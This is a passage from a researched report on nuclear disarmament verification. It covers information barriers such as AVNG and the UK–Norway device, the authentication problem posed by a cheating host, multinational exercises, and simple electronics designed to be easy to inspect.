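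A doctored processor could pass the hash check by keeping a clean copy of the software and calculating the hash from that. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* acknowledges two other weaknesses: the device that recorded the spectrum sat outside the protected canister, and the software check did not cover the data in one of the chips inside. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third that keeps the red and black sides. *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) explores mixing in other radioactive material so that the template itself would not be secret.

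### The plan for Mayak

Kouzes and Fuller expected Russia to supply and operate the equipment at the Mayak storage facility while American inspectors watched. Under their plan, the Americans would do most of the authentication before the facility opened. They might observe the manufacture, and they would read all the source code and rebuild the programs from it with the original tools. They would also photograph the circuit boards and examine a complete duplicate of the equipment in private. Once the facility was operating, they would have only limited access. On each visit they might inspect seals, review surveillance video, compare the installed software with a reference copy and test the equipment on randomly chosen radiation sources.

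Kouzes and Fuller graded the resulting confidence from 0 to 4, by analogy with the Common Criteria levels. For monitoring equipment they preferred level 3, which requires high resistance to exploitation and independent testers to repeat some of the developer's tests. Only level 4, the highest they thought affordable, requires the developer to search systematically for covert channels. Both levels depend heavily on the developer's documents and cooperation, and at Mayak the developer would have worked for the host.

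Inspectors' access to host-built equipment is also limited for reasons unrelated to cheating. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when both sides design it, because it must meet the host facility's safety, health and security rules. The site is usually secret too, so the inspector depends on the host for entry, electrical power and large plutonium samples. The inspector therefore has to rely mostly on the design, the duplicate and whatever the host agrees to demonstrate.

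### AVNG

The Trilateral specialists had planned a Russian-built prototype for the same storage facility. It became the AVNG ("Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays"). The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it in consultation with the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore. Luke recalls that in the early years the specialists met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and exchanged emails freely. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) notes that the Russians relied more on software to control access to information than the Americans had, and shielded a whole room instead of separate cabinets.

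The AVNG tested the three Trilateral attributes, with a mass threshold of two kilograms. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains how its two computers were meant to make open-mode tests more convincing. The control computer registered whether the container was classified. The measurement computer could send data to the control computer but not receive any from it, so it got no direct signal that the mode had changed. This would defeat a hidden switch in the measurement computer that relied on such a signal, but not a switch triggered by the item itself or a switch in the control computer.

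VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room in an open area, with a telephone link to the secure area where the equipment stood. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that later appeared in the video. They also chose one of the plutonium sources to be measured. At their request, the operators attempted a calibration with an empty container, which failed as expected.

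Russia had made four plutonium sources for the tests. Specialists had measured them at another Russian institute and sealed them in containers, and the Americans had checked the analysis of those measurements. Grooves in the containers marked the sources as unclassified. On the last day, the operators filled in a groove so that the AVNG would treat a source as classified, and measured that source in secure mode.

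Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement produced the correct pattern of lights, including one on a decoy made of californium and europium. The system also shut down properly when the operators opened a door in secure mode or pressed the emergency stop. But the only source measured in secure mode could not turn all three lamps green, because it had too little plutonium and too high a share of plutonium-240. The account of the three days includes no measurement of the two-kilogram source, whose mass and composition were both at the thresholds, or of a real weapon component.

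The video checks were good evidence that the Americans were watching that day's measurements, but much weaker evidence that the equipment contained nothing it should not. MacArthur (2011) draws the same distinction in *Joint Development*, writing that joint development helps to answer "Could it work?" but not "Is it working?" He warns that joint development may create a false sense of security.

Los Alamos documents differ on whether the AVNG was a joint development. Smith and MacArthur call it "jointly developed", but MacArthur and colleagues had written in 2012 that it explored some of the issues "rather than being a true joint development". The 2012 description fits better, because the Americans helped design the AVNG but VNIIEF built it and ran the demonstration.

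Even so, the AVNG is good evidence that specialists from two rival states can agree on a detailed design and get it built. Luke concluded that joint design is possible but takes a lot of work. He thought the project had taken much too long, delayed by staff turnover, budgets and policymakers.

### Why no treaty used these systems

Governments did not conclude the agreements that would have required these systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* records that in 1995 Russia broke off government talks on exchanging stockpile data and monitoring storage sites, saying it needed to review its policy. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow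 for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. By September 2002, the Bush and Putin administrations had both decided to end the Initiative. The AVNG, which had been specified under the Initiative, was finished almost seven years later. START and New START limited deployed warheads but did not require anyone to measure the plutonium inside them.

The Initiative's working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying such material, though this judgement applied to plutonium. Cliff and colleagues write that the parties had still not agreed on how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if an item failed. An inspector who sees only a red light cannot tell whether the host cheated or the detector broke, and the host cannot show the spectrum to prove its innocence. These gaps might have delayed a treaty, but the governments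 gave up before they had to resolve them. Nicholas and colleagues later described measurement as "done" and certification as having a toolkit, but authentication was still the main research effort. By then, Britain and Norway were developing their own information barrier.

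## The UK–Norway information barrier

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two countries for a treaty review conference, this was the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons. Unlike the Russian and American specialists behind the AVNG, the Norwegians did not know how to build a warhead, and the British could not lawfully tell them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members from acquiring them. It also commits every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and the Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a state like theirs could help verify that disarmament.

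A state that is not allowed to see the measurement has particular reason to want a say in the device. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation VERTIC observed the project, wrote that the state without nuclear weapons would need to take part directly in designing, manufacturing and certifying the barrier. The partners had started from a similar view. In a presentation to treaty members, the UK-Norway Initiative (2009) listed its first assumptions: people would trust a solution only if both sides had developed it, complex equipment would be hard to authenticate, and even a successful authentication would be hard to prove to decision makers without technical training. Tolk had advised a Norwegian study group in June 2007 that designers should plan for authentication from the first concept.

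### Torland and Luvania

The partners also staged inspections to learn how foreign inspectors might work inside a nuclear weapons site. In their scenario, the kingdom of Torland had ten "Odin" bombs and invited inspectors from Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons, to monitor the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so the hosts had no real warhead secrets to reveal and each country saw the problem from the other's position. As a further precaution, the mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope, instead of plutonium. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* notes that this substitute let the participants discuss the technical problems freely.

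On a first visit in December 2008, the two teams negotiated what the inspectors could do. Luvania asked to measure the bomb outside its container, to be sure the radiation came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. Cliff and colleagues report that Torland suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape.

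The teams simulated the dismantlement in June 2009. Torland's staff took the bomb apart in stages, out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors had the rooms swept for hidden radioactive material and then sealed. After each stage, Torland's staff used the barrier, under the inspectors' supervision, on the container that supposedly held the plutonium. They scanned all the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors before letting them leave.

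Torland supplied the equipment for the high-security area. To prevent it from swapping the seals, the inspectors added glitter in an adhesive, which formed a random pattern. They compared photographs of the pattern outside the high-security area, using their own software. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, which gave some inspectors the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

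Both teams finished the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations. But the players had assumed that the equipment was already authenticated and certified, and neither side tried to cheat. The partners also found that no measurement or document could prove that the object presented at the start was an Odin bomb. They called this the initialisation problem.

### A less helpful host

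In December 2010 Britain played Torland and Norway inspected, in a low-security building on a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* (2012), the teams used the same documents as before, but the planners told the hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. Torland refused to release site plans or describe the construction of the weapon container. It allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage facility, for at most 75 minutes. It counted the changing area as part of the facility, so the inspectors spent much of that time putting on protective clothing.

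Torland also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, so that the inspectors could not take covert measurements. Luvania replied that both sides needed to trust the equipment, and the two teams agreed to try random selection on the seals. The inspectors picked two sets from the host's stock and took one away for destructive analysis. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors had to keep in view. Both sides lost sight of these seals at some points before the host's staff applied them, so somebody could have swapped them. This made the destructive analysis weaker evidence about the seals on the container.

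The inspectors achieved their objectives for the visit but had less confidence in the results than in those of the earlier exercises. One reason was that they knew too little about the room and the container to judge whether the host might deceive a radiation detector there. The host's manner had also changed, which suggests that some of the high confidence in 2009 came from Torland's helpfulness.

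Norway and the United Kingdom returned to this problem in a second working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They distinguished trust, an expectation about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. They warned that when a host and inspector become familiar with each other, one of them may mistake trust in the other for confidence in the process.

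### The barrier and its plutonium test

The barrier consists of a germanium detector, which measures the energies of gamma rays precisely, and a portable, battery-powered electronic unit. The unit records the spectrum, analyses it, shows a green or a red light and then deletes the data. The partners chose a precise detector because it would be harder to fool, although the barrier then had to conceal a more detailed spectrum.

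The 2009 version recognised only cobalt-60. A later version looks for plutonium and compares the amounts of two of its isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio of the first to the second. In outline, the test works as follows:

1. The detector collects gamma rays through the wall of the closed container.
2. The software finds peaks in the spectrum that belong to each isotope and fits a curve to them, to separate them from the background.
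3. It converts the sizes of the peaks into a ratio, using the known rate at which each isotope emits gamma rays of that energy.
4. It compares the ratio with the agreed threshold and turns on the green or the red light.

Suppose the minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is ten to one, the inverse of the Trilateral Initiative's limit. Plutonium with 6.6 per cent plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239 has a ratio of about 14 to one and passes. Plutonium from the spent fuel of an ordinary power reactor has a ratio of perhaps two or three to one and fails.

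The ratio does not depend on the amount of material, so a small piece of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as easily as a whole pit if it gave off enough radiation for a clear spectrum. The partners had proposed adding a minimum-mass test in 2010, but noted that it would work only if the host's declaration gave some indication of the mass, which the host might consider too sensitive to reveal.

To make unauthorised changes easy to spot, the partners built the electronic unit from standard commercial components, divided it into modules and avoided needlessly complex calculations. They also wrote two versions of the software, both performing the same analysis, to find out which was easier to authenticate. The version in Ada, a programming language, is fairly easy to read, but an inspector must also trust the compiler that translates it into the processor's instructions. The version in assembly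 language corresponds closely to those instructions, so an inspector can compare it with the installed code much more directly, but needs more effort to work out what a long program does. The partners did not say which version was easier to authenticate in their 2015 paper.

### Who built it and who would check it

The two countries built separate prototypes from a shared design. AWE built one, and Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and Defence Research Establishment built the other. Both prototypes went through an agreed series of tests before the 2009 exercise. Each country could, in principle, compare the prototype it had built with the other's.

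In a real inspection, the host would supply the barrier, and the inspector would rely partly on duplicate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Because the replacement would also come from the host, this check, like other kinds of random selection, gives evidence about the host's stock of modules rather than the specific module in use.

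After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. A cheating host would have the most reason to alter that module.

The partners did not try out these checks in the 2009 exercise, although in their 2010 paper they called authentication, certification and the chain of custody of equipment vital to a verification regime.

### Results from cobalt, plutonium and spent fuel

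The barrier gave the correct green light all four times the inspectors relied on it in June 2009. Since the cobalt was in the container each time, the exercise did not show whether a decoy would have produced a red light.

The plutonium tests were more demanding. In autumn 2012, the partners took the barrier to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured samples with a range of isotopic ratios and masses of hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, were present. The partners then modified the barrier to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. They used the results to evaluate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item under laboratory conditions, but their 2015 paper gave no figures. They also considered a result harder to interpret when the item's composition is unknown,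 as it would be to an inspector.

Some of the Norwegian researchers later re-examined the method in *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019), using spectra from the barrier's development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks, and they judged that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also analysed how other radioactive sources might spoil the result.

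*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to spent reactor fuel. The ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established analysis program, but other radioactive substances in the fuel contributed to some discrepancies. A cheating host might add such substances, so these discrepancies affect authentication as well as accuracy.

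### What the partners said remained unsolved

In 2010 the partners wrote that the barrier was not yet ready for use and needed peer review. They had also noticed that it became more complicated as they added functions, which worked against their aim of simplicity. A barrier that tests only for the presence of a material is easy to inspect, but the wrong object can easily pass the test. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, included among the joint lessons that authenticating and certifying equipment "may be elaborate".

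By 2015 the partners had a working plutonium test but were no more optimistic about authentication. They described the barrier as a research tool and said that several factors would make it challenging to use in practice. They called authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping it under a chain of custody, "elaborate and time-consuming processes". They had also concluded that nobody could identify in advance every risk that authentication had to guard against, because the risks depend on each treaty's inspection procedures. Delegates from 12 states without nuclear weapons had already widely accepted, at a 2011 workshop in London, that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technical development.

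### Whether joint design removes the dilemma

The case for joint design is that if both parties write the specification, neither has to accept a black box, and both can use the same document for their checks. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of "equipment authentication" effectively merges the two parties' checks. It requires both parties to approve the equipment as conforming to an agreed specification, incapable of acquiring sensitive information and limited to agreed tasks. Joint design also matters more when the equipment's only output is a coloured light.

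These are real advantages, but they concern the design. As MacArthur observed of joint development, they do not show that a particular unit is working. Joint design provides documents that both sides accept, and any part that does not appear in them is immediately suspect. Somebody still has to compare the complete unit with those documents and privately test duplicates, as Geelhood and colleagues recommend, and the host is still the last party to have the device.

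Britain and Norway initially left the detector and its supporting electronics out of the project, and they bought the components of the electronic unit rather than designing them. A joint circuit diagram can show which commercial chip belongs in a socket but not everything the manufacturer put inside the chip. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* criticises inspection systems for relying on unique hardware and software, and recommends a common platform that many people have tested intensively. A custom device made by two governments does not get that much scrutiny.

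Two design teams can also make the same mistake, and any flaw in the peak-fitting method would have affected both countries' units. The partners published the algorithm in detail, which lets outsiders look for such flaws but also helps anyone who wants to exploit them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a further gap in knowledge between the designers. The partners avoided discussing anything that could help a state build a weapon, so the Norwegians helped design a warhead detector without knowing what spectrum a warhead produces. In a real inspection, only the host would know whether something in its warheads might disturb the analysis, though an inspector from a rival nuclear power could at least make an informed guess based on their own country's weapons.

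Britain and Norway are also allies and founding members of NATO, so neither had much reason to suspect the other of installing a hidden switch or a transmitter. Their project is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons can develop verification equipment together and still protect weapon secrets, but much weaker evidence that a rival would trust the equipment's green light. The partners claimed only that joint design "can help to ensure confidence".

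Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, considered electronic barriers inherently at risk of tampering and snooping, and proposed a measurement that never records the secret information. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, acknowledged that researchers had explored only a limited number of approaches. By then, Britain and Norway were considering forming a small group with other states to continue the work.

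## The International Partnership and the Quad exercise

Britain and Norway designed their information barrier as a pair, and most earlier research on verifying disarmament had also involved two states at a time. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reviewed 15 years of such work with Britain alone. Research by two states is enough for a treaty between two nuclear powers, but in an agreement with many members, a state that had no part in designing or checking the lamp box would have to trust those that did. FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019) describes how British research became more international over the previous decade and came to include Sweden.

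### The Partnership's 14 steps

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) grew out of two separate efforts. According to IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017), US State Department officials began considering an informal group of countries to look for technical solutions in late 2013. In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) finished a two-year study that recommended building up a worldwide body of verification experts, from states with and without nuclear weapons. The State Department announced the Partnership that December, with NTI as its partner.

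More than 25 states take part in the Partnership, including the United States, Britain and France. Russia and China, whose warheads the United States would most want to inspect, sent observers during the first phase but did not become partners.

In its first phase, which ended in November 2017, the Partnership set out 14 steps that take a warhead from its missile to the disposal of its parts. It concentrated on steps 6 to 10, which take place at the dismantlement facility.

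| Steps | What the host does | How inspectors monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Stores the weapon in a sealed container and moves it within the facility | Chain of custody, and a radiation measurement through an information barrier |
| 8 | Takes the weapon apart | No access during the work |
| 9–10 | Moves the nuclear and explosive parts and stores them separately | Chain of custody, and further measurements of the containers |

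The measurements could test for the presence or absence of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or explosives, for the mixture of isotopes, or for a minimum mass. The experts considered an information barrier essential for measuring the nuclear material. They concluded that existing ideas "should make possible" dismantlement monitored by many states, but that information barriers needed more work to become usable systems.

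They also assumed that the host would comply fully and cooperate with the inspectors, which excludes the cheating host that authentication is meant to catch. Their conclusion reasonably supports the idea that an honest host could satisfy many inspectors without giving away its designs, but it provides little evidence about a host that has installed a hidden switch.

The second phase, from March 2018 to December 2019, included five practical exercises and technology demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. In one of them, the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise (NuDiVe), Germany and France focused on inspection procedures and on how the participants dealt with one another. They ran a second NuDiVe in April 2022 at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, and according to IPNDV, it used more advanced verification technology. Exercises like these are good for exposing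 unworkable procedures, but they can test authentication only if somebody plants a fault in the equipment for the inspectors to find.

The Partnership has recently produced more plans than results. Hiroshima Prefecture, which publishes a yearly review of disarmament, reports that at a working meeting in 2025 the partners identified three possibilities for future work: an exercise in verifying transport, wider use of national means of verification, and new technologies that might raise confidence. Other bodies are working on the same problems. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces that a separate expert panel will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December. With no treaty under negotiation, VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* urges governments to support the Partnership and preserve what earlier negotiators learned.

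### LETTERPRESS

In 2015, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a smaller group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Two of its four members have nuclear weapons. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. That date comes from the Quad's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). Vavrek and colleagues give 2020, the year of the Quad's written report on the exercise.

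The planners spent two years preparing, in five groups that dealt with management, protocol, simulation, technology and training. The players took the parts of hosts and inspectors. In the scenario, the host had withdrawn some warheads from deployment, and the inspectors followed them through storage and transport up to their delivery for dismantlement, the part of the path that comes before the Partnership's steps 6 to 10. The inspectors had three main tasks:

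- They tested ways of maintaining the chain of custody while the warheads were in storage and on the move.
- They practised visiting a nuclear weapons site under the host's restrictions.
- They tried out equipment and techniques for confirming that the host's declaration of what was on the site was complete.

The exercise also covered warheads that would stay in service, and the players compared these with the warheads being retired. Such a comparison could help with the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway had encountered, which is how to prove that the first warhead is genuine. A warhead that inspectors pick at random from a deployed missile is more likely to be genuine, because a host that relies on its missiles has little reason to load them with fakes.

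*CoC Options* (Smartt and Marleau, 2016) surveyed the chain-of-custody technology that the organisers could make available. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded within the game and that both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states contributed to verification. Britain told a treaty meeting in 2019 that the Quad had drawn lessons about how multinational inspection teams function (quoted in Hiroshima for Peace, *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*).

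These findings mostly concern the custody of warheads, not joint custody of the measuring devices and their data. Vavrek and colleagues note that LETTERPRESS concentrated more on verification than on authentication. The Quad's 2022 Data Authentication Demonstration explored how far a host and an inspector could each trust the hardware, software and data, but in 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem. As in the UK–Norway project, the players in the 2017 exercise came from friendly countries, so their success is weak evidence that a team whose members distrust one another would succeed.

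A later Quad exercise came closer to the hardest conditions for authentication. In 2024, about 40 people from the four countries used a disused facility at Sandia National Laboratories to represent a plant that makes and dismantles nuclear weapons. According to DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, the new element was continuous monitoring to make sure that nobody was secretly producing or maintaining weapons there. Like IAEA safeguards equipment, such monitors stay on site between visits, so the host has months to tamper with them.

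### Counting a leak in bits

To share one barrier, states need a way to measure how much it reveals. Designers had relied on rules of thumb, such as keeping the secret side small and simple. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues proposed treating the barrier as a communication channel from the warhead to the inspector and measuring its leakage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

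Let X be the secret and Y the light that the inspector sees. A perfect barrier would leave the inspector's beliefs about X unchanged whichever light came on. But that can happen only if X and Y are statistically independent, and a useful light normally depends on physical properties that are related to the secret. The average amount that the light reveals is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

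where the sum runs over every combination of secret and light. The term p(x,y) is the probability of that combination, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of the secret and the light taken separately. If the two are independent, every logarithm is zero and nothing leaks.

The result depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host can't know. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore take the highest value over all the beliefs the inspector might hold. They would also measure in bits how much the inspector learns from the light about whether the item is genuine. The two sides could then compare designs on a common scale and look for one that reveals little about the secret but a lot about the item's authenticity.

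They tried this in a simulation. Each genuine item contained caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which. A detector counted gamma rays in one range of energies. The cobalt version gave about 1,510 counts per second and the yttrium version about 1,450, while three fakes gave 1,020, 1,700 and 1,750. Barrier A accepted any count within a single band around 1,480, the average for the genuine items. Barrier B used two bands, one centred on each version's count rate.

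Barrier B gave strong evidence that an item was genuine but leaked a lot of information about the second isotope at every band width. Barrier A leaked nearly 0.8 of a possible 1 bit when its band was about 144 counts either side of the average. A green result can reveal the isotope even though both genuine versions turn the light green. If the inspector already suspects that the container holds either the genuine cobalt version or the fake that contains yttrium, a green light shows that the item is genuine and contains cobalt.

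Barrier A leaked very little with a band of less than about 38 counts either side, and Reinhardt and colleagues suggested that this might be a reasonable design for their example. But radioactive decay is random, and the published count rates imply that even at 38 counts either side, a genuine item would pass a one-second test only about 55 per cent of the time. An honest host would therefore appear to be cheating in nearly half of its inspections. A longer count would reduce the random scatter, but it would also make the two genuine versions easier to tell apart.

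The measure covers only the channel the parties have modeled. If the box contains a hidden transmitter, the real leakage may be enormous without changing the calculated figure. The measure can help rivals agree on a design, but the host must still certify each device.

### How repeated tests reveal a secret

Reinhardt and colleagues considered a single measurement. Vavrek and colleagues put the usual output of an information barrier at only one to six bits, but an inspection regime would make many measurements.

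Suppose the inspector knows a warhead contains between 2,000 and 3,600 grams of plutonium and considers each of the sixteen 100-gram bands in that range equally likely. Finding the right band takes four bits of information, since 2^4 is 16. Suppose also that the detector is exact, a green light means the mass is at or above the threshold, and the inspector may change the threshold between tests. The real mass is 2,940 grams.

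| Test | Threshold | Light | Range still possible | Total learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 g | Green | 2,800–3,600 g | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3,200 g | Red | 2,800–3,200 g | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3,000 g | Red | 2,800–3,000 g | 3 bits |
| 4 | 2,900 g | Green | 2,900–3,000 g | 4 bits |

Four harmless-looking answers have located the mass to within 100 grams, and three more would narrow it to about 12.

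The obvious defence is to set one threshold that nearly every genuine item will pass. With a threshold of 2,100 grams, 15 of the 16 bands give a green light, and the average leak falls to 0.34 bits. This figure assumes that the inspector considers all the bands equally likely. If the inspector had concluded from intelligence reports that there was an even chance the mass was below 2,100 grams, the same light would reveal a full bit. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case.

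Even a fixed threshold can leak information about the mass if the detector is imprecise. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 grams, the mass is 2,050 grams, and random errors are typically about 50 grams. The light will be green in about 84 per cent of tests. An inspector who knows the detector's error can estimate the mass from that percentage, to within about 8 grams after a hundred tests. If the mass were 2,250 grams, practically every test would be green, and the inspector would learn only that the mass was well above the threshold.

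A host can therefore limit the leak by setting the threshold well below the true mass and restricting repeat tests. But a lower threshold lets a cheating host hold back more plutonium and still pass. Restricting repeat tests is also hard, because measuring a hundred nearly identical warheads once each would reveal much the same information as measuring one warhead a hundred times.

### Whether more inspectors help

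Adding inspecting states helps most when every copy of a device has the same flaw, because a single laboratory may miss it however many copies it dismantles. If five laboratories work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the flaw, the host's chance of getting it past inspection falls from 90 per cent with one laboratory to 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, with five. The improvement is smaller if the laboratories use the same tools or learned their methods from one another, as close allies may well have done.

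Several states can also make random selection more trustworthy by choosing the device together, since one of the inspecting states might secretly be helping the host. Each state can commit to a secret number by publishing a hash of it. Once all the hashes are published, the states reveal their numbers and add them up, and the last digit of the total picks one of ten devices. The choice is random as long as at least one state picked its number at random and every state has to reveal the number it committed to.

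The host takes on more risk when more states are involved, because every state that supplies or handles a component could have hidden something in it. A leak also does more damage when some of the inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons. Knowing a warhead's rough plutonium mass would add little to what American or Russian designers could guess, but it might help a country that has never built a bomb. The information barrier therefore has to be strict enough for the least knowledgeable state taking part, even if a rival nuclear power could safely see more. The Quad's members maintain that states with and without nuclear weapons can work together on verification without promoting proliferation. Their exercise supports this for research and role-play, though it did not test an information barrier's secrecy against a team determined to break it.

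If four inspecting states could each run one test with a threshold of their own choosing, they could pool their answers and learn all four bits in the example above. If they all watch one device with one agreed threshold, they learn no more together than a single inspector would, and the host has only one design to certify. The states can still examine duplicates of the device separately, so more inspectors probably make authentication easier under this arrangement without making certification much harder, although a leak could do more harm.

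The host still has the device last, however, so a team from thirty states that leaves a sealed box unwatched is as vulnerable to tampering as a team from one. The states also differ in their ability to examine the device. A government without a laboratory that can look inside a modern chip gains little from the right to take a duplicate home. It has to rely on another state's findings unless the device is simple enough for its own engineers to check.

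## Electronics simple enough to inspect

Most designers of information barriers aimed for simplicity, but few achieved it. Kütt and Glaser record that the equipment the United States demonstrated at Los Alamos in 2000 used Intel 386 and 486 processors running DOS and Windows, with four computers collecting data and a fifth combining the results. In Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), Glaser says that one of the Russian inspectors who visited in the early 2000s, probably for this demonstration, remarked that what they had seen proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

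### Why modern chips defeat inspection

An inspector can check a circuit made of large parts by looking at it or X-raying it. A modern chip contains millions of transistors with features about 50 nanometres across. Kowitt and colleagues point out that these features are far too small for X-ray imaging to show. No current technique can rule out the addition of a few thousand transistors.

Even a perfect image of the chip would not show what the processor will do, because that also depends on its software. A detector usually has its own firmware (the software built into a device), and the analysis program uses libraries written by other people. Manufacturers often refuse to disclose their code. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) add in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that commercial radiation detectors have become less suitable because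 most now have wireless data transfer and smartphone interfaces. Twenty years earlier, a simple commercial detector might have been acceptable near a warhead.

Some chips also contain functions that their buyers don't know about. A customer configures a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) by loading a file that determines how the chip's logic elements connect. According to ISI's *BRACE*, manufacturers commonly include undisclosed functions in these chips for self-testing, trying out new features, saving money or hiding faults. Even a complete review of the customer's design would not cover these functions.

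### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier based on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, and its eight-micrometre features are about 160 times as wide as those on a 50-nanometre chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, which gives inspectors a public reference that no government controls.

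Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. First, it has so little computing power that hiding a backdoor or switch in its software would be extremely difficult. Second, it is implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s built in a still-undiscovered flaw that would defeat a warhead detector not yet designed.

Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards and a sodium-iodide gamma-ray detector. One board supplies high voltage to the detector and the other turns its pulses into numbers. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. It then compares the result with a template by calculating

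χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T,

where M is the number of gamma rays in a band, T is the number in the same band of the template, and the sum covers all 12 bands. A large χ² (chi-squared) means a poor match. In the trial, the genuine item was a cobalt-60 source and the fake was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. The prototype measured each 150 times, and a threshold of 100 separated all the genuine results from the fakes. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full.

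Glaser told Princeton University that a backdoor in the chip would be "basically" impossible. That claim is reasonable for a genuine old chip, but an inspector first has to know that the chip is genuine. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a cheating host could put a different circuit in the same package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm the design with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to establish the chip's age or origin. Even a genuine old chip doesn't protect against new software or altered boards. The prototype's boards contain a commercial high-voltage module and a separate chip that digitises the pulses, and an altered digitiser could falsify the readings before they reached the trusted processor.

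### An analogue barrier without software

Kowitt and colleagues object that an inspector must still authenticate a vintage computer's software and stored data. They also write that every digital platform contains parts smaller than a micrometre, though this is not true of the original 6502. Their own barrier consists of about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, with no processor or software. The parts are roughly a centimetre in size, and any electronics supplier sells many of them. An inspector can X-ray each part, test it on a bench or cut it open.

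The barrier uses neutrons instead of gamma rays. A generator sends short bursts of neutrons through the object to a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive first, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. Each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies, called resonances, and therefore leaves gaps at particular arrival times. A full record of arrival times would reveal a lot about a warhead, so the circuit counts neutrons only during agreed windows:

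1. After each burst, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, and its voltage serves as a clock.
2. Two circuits compare this voltage with set levels and mark the start and end of the window, to within ten billionths of a second.
3. An amplifier passes the detector's pulses during the window and diverts them to ground at all other times.
4. The next stage keeps pulses of the size that neutrons produce and rejects most of those from gamma rays.
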